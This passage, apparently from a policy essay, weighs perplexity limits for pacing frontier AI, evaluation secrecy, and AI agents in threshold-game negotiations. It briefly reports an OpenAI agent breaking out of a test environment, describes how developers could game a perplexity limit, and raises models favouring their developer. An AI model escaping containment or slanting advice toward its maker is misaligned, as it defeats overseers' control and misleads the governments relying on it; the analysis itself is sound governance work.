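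Good evidence supports the objection about the later stage. Lorica points out that two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, performed about equally well at text prediction but had capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. Under a limit on perplexity, the two would have counted as equally dangerous.

The companies also describe the danger differently. Altman and Brockman want to limit how capable AI becomes relative to people. Kaplan worries about AI improving itself without human oversight, which depends on how a company uses its models as well as how capable they are. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* accordingly proposes measuring how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how companies divide their computing power. Compliance with a perplexity limit would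 not show whether a company had handed all its research to AI or kept people in charge.

### Could a perplexity limit work?

Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, still consider such a limit better than none. As an extreme example of how a developer could cheat, they describe a model that never produces the letter Z. It could be extremely capable, but its perplexity is infinite because it gives every word containing that letter a probability of zero. Auditors would notice this trick, though perhaps not a subtler one. An honest developer might also change its training method for good reasons and leave everyone unsure whether the old measure still applied.

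Larsen and colleagues also worry that developers barred from training better models could still discover and accumulate better methods. If someone stole those methods, or if the limit ended, capabilities could jump. They would therefore also restrict research on training methods. They accept that models may already be good enough at prediction for reinforcement learning alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher, but see this as a reason to add other limits later.

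A fixed limit could also become outdated quickly. Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the logarithm of OpenAI's perplexity fell by about 0.022 per year until early 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 per year. If developers agreed to stop 0.05 below the current level, they would take more than two years to reach that limit at the old pace but less than four months at the new one. The figures come from a test on OpenAI's own code, so other developers' numbers aren't directly comparable. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could easily create a shared test.

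Other measures have problems too. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Their organisation, METR, evaluates AI models and also examined how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could state their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers. Much of the removed evidence also had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several organisations more regular access.

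Developers have taken a few steps against their own commercial interests. Constantin reports that OpenAI temporarily stopped work on its strongest models in September after an agent broke out of a test environment. OpenAI says the pause put it at a competitive disadvantage. Pachocki acknowledged that publishing perplexity figures would show competitors where OpenAI stood, and Anthropic published its own figures within two weeks. This exchange resembles the small instalments that Schelling recommended for building trust. In the ten-round game in Magdeburg, early contributions predicted later ones better than proposals did, so these steps may be more informative than statements of principle. But there are few of them, and the only evidence of how much the pause disadvantaged OpenAI is the company's own account.

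### How the AI problem differs from the games

In the games, generous players can make up for others who give less because only the group's total counts. In AI, a single developer that crosses the danger level might cause the catastrophe. If six developers each had an independent 95% chance of keeping to a limit, the chance that all six would do so would be about 74%. A developer that expects a rival to cross the danger level gains little safety by holding back, which is why OpenAI argues for shared rules.

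Uncertainty about the danger level makes this worse, as in Barrett and Dannenberg's theory. Each small improvement brings a guaranteed commercial gain and only slightly raises the risk. An agreed limit would give developers a precise target, but going slightly past it wouldn't cause a catastrophe, just as slightly exceeding 1.5°C doesn't. Without inspections and penalties, the limit would help developers coordinate but wouldn't give them an incentive to comply. The Montreal Protocol created such an incentive through trade restrictions.

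### Negotiators' use of AI

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no published account of an AI system bargaining for a state over climate, pandemics or AI. It is harder to rule out that delegates use AI for drafting and analysis, because they can use a chatbot without leaving a public record. In the pandemic talks, countries asked WHO's staff to prepare discussion papers on laboratories and sequence databases, and planned informal meetings to develop draft text. Negotiators could use AI for this kind of work without giving it any authority.

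Simulation has a better record, though in research rather than diplomacy. Experimenters have used language-model agents in place of people in a climate-finance game and in Port of Mars. These experiments don't show that governments rely on such simulations.

### Drafting, analysis and simulation

An AI system that only drafts or summarizes can still affect cooperation by changing what negotiators believe about the threshold. Suppose one player in the poker-chip game reads in an AI summary that the threshold is 150, when it could be anywhere from 100 to 200. The player gives an equal share of 15 chips. If the other nine give 7.7 each, the average in Magdeburg, the pot holds about 84 chips, which is below the lowest possible threshold, so the catastrophe is certain. The player ends up €5.25 worse off than if they had given nothing.

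If all ten players trusted the same tool and gave 15 chips each, the mistake would leave them better off on average than if nobody gave anything, but they would believe they were safe when they had only an even chance of avoiding catastrophe. These results are calculated from the payoffs, and no experiment has tested such a tool. A climate briefing that presents 2°C as the point where danger begins could have a similar effect.

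Montero-Porras and colleagues showed that language models often keep a contribution that someone has already filled in, depending on how the prompt introduces it. A suggested share of vaccines in a draft of the pathogen annex may similarly influence an AI system reviewing it, but nobody has tested this. If several delegations used the same model, its suggestion might become an obvious compromise, but it might also spread one error to all of them before anyone noticed.

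Governments that rehearse talks with simulated opponents would need to allow for two differences that experiments have found between AI agents and people. Agents in the large prisoners' dilemma experiment by Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues were much more alike than people, so a simulation could make unusual outcomes look rarer than they are. Groups of agents can also fail at a different moment. When the threshold was known, the models tested by Huynh and colleagues kept up with the required pace until the last round, whereas people often start slowly and catch up. Experiments have not yet tested whether simulated diplomats differ from real ones in the same ways.

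### Bargaining for a principal

The experiments have partly examined four choices that matter more when an agent has authority to bargain. The table separates what they found from what the findings suggest for negotiations under an uncertain threshold.

| | Tested | Inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the agent's goal | With a known threshold, telling models that only their own payoff counted changed how much most of them gave | With a wide range of possible thresholds, agents with that goal would give little or nothing |
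| What the agent knows about the range | People gave less when the range was wide than when they knew the threshold | Agents that reason about their incentives would react in the same direction, perhaps more sharply |
| Whether others can exploit the agent | Some models kept paying when their payments were useless, and some earned much less than others from contracts | Opponents could find these habits by practising against a public model before the talks |
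| Whether many parties use the same model | Some groups that always succeeded with one model usually failed after a different model replaced one member | States that use the same model could coordinate more easily but also fail together |

In climate talks, the goal a government gives its agent may matter more than the agent's skill. In the earlier illustration, one country produces 1% of world emissions. An agent told to consider only that country's costs and losses would correctly advise against a cut that would cost the country more than it saved in losses, even if the same cut would be worthwhile when every country made it. A more capable agent would follow this reasoning more reliably. The government could instead tell its agent to seek the best result for all countries, but it would then need to check that the agent didn't keep conceding to countries that offered nothing in return.

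A government could also let its agent offer more only if others do the same. This would be safer than fixed generosity, but it would depend on good information about what others had done. Emission figures are too uncertain to support a rule that reacts to small yearly changes. In experiments, human-written programs that reacted to other players sometimes left groups just short of the target.

Speed is a stronger argument for delegating to AI agents in a pandemic, because cases can multiply while officials deliberate. An agent could release a genetic sequence as soon as a pathogen met the agreed definition. But if the definition were vague, each country's agent could interpret it to suit that country. Enforced contracts reduced selfish play among the models in *CoopEval*, but a program can't force a country to hand over vaccines in an emergency.

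Talks about AI add a conflict of interest. A government that used a model from OpenAI or Anthropic to negotiate capability limits would depend on a company subject to those limits. No experiment in the threshold-game literature has tested whether a model favours its developer in this situation. Using models from several companies would make a bias easier to spot but would also bring back the coordination problems of mixed groups.

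An agent might be more useful for checking compliance than for bargaining. It could examine evidence that a company won't publish and report only whether the company had kept to the limit. This would address the secrecy that restricted METR's published assessment, provided both sides trusted the agent and could verify which version was running. It wouldn't settle how to interpret ambiguous evidence, and a simple verdict could hide human evaluators' disagreements about it.
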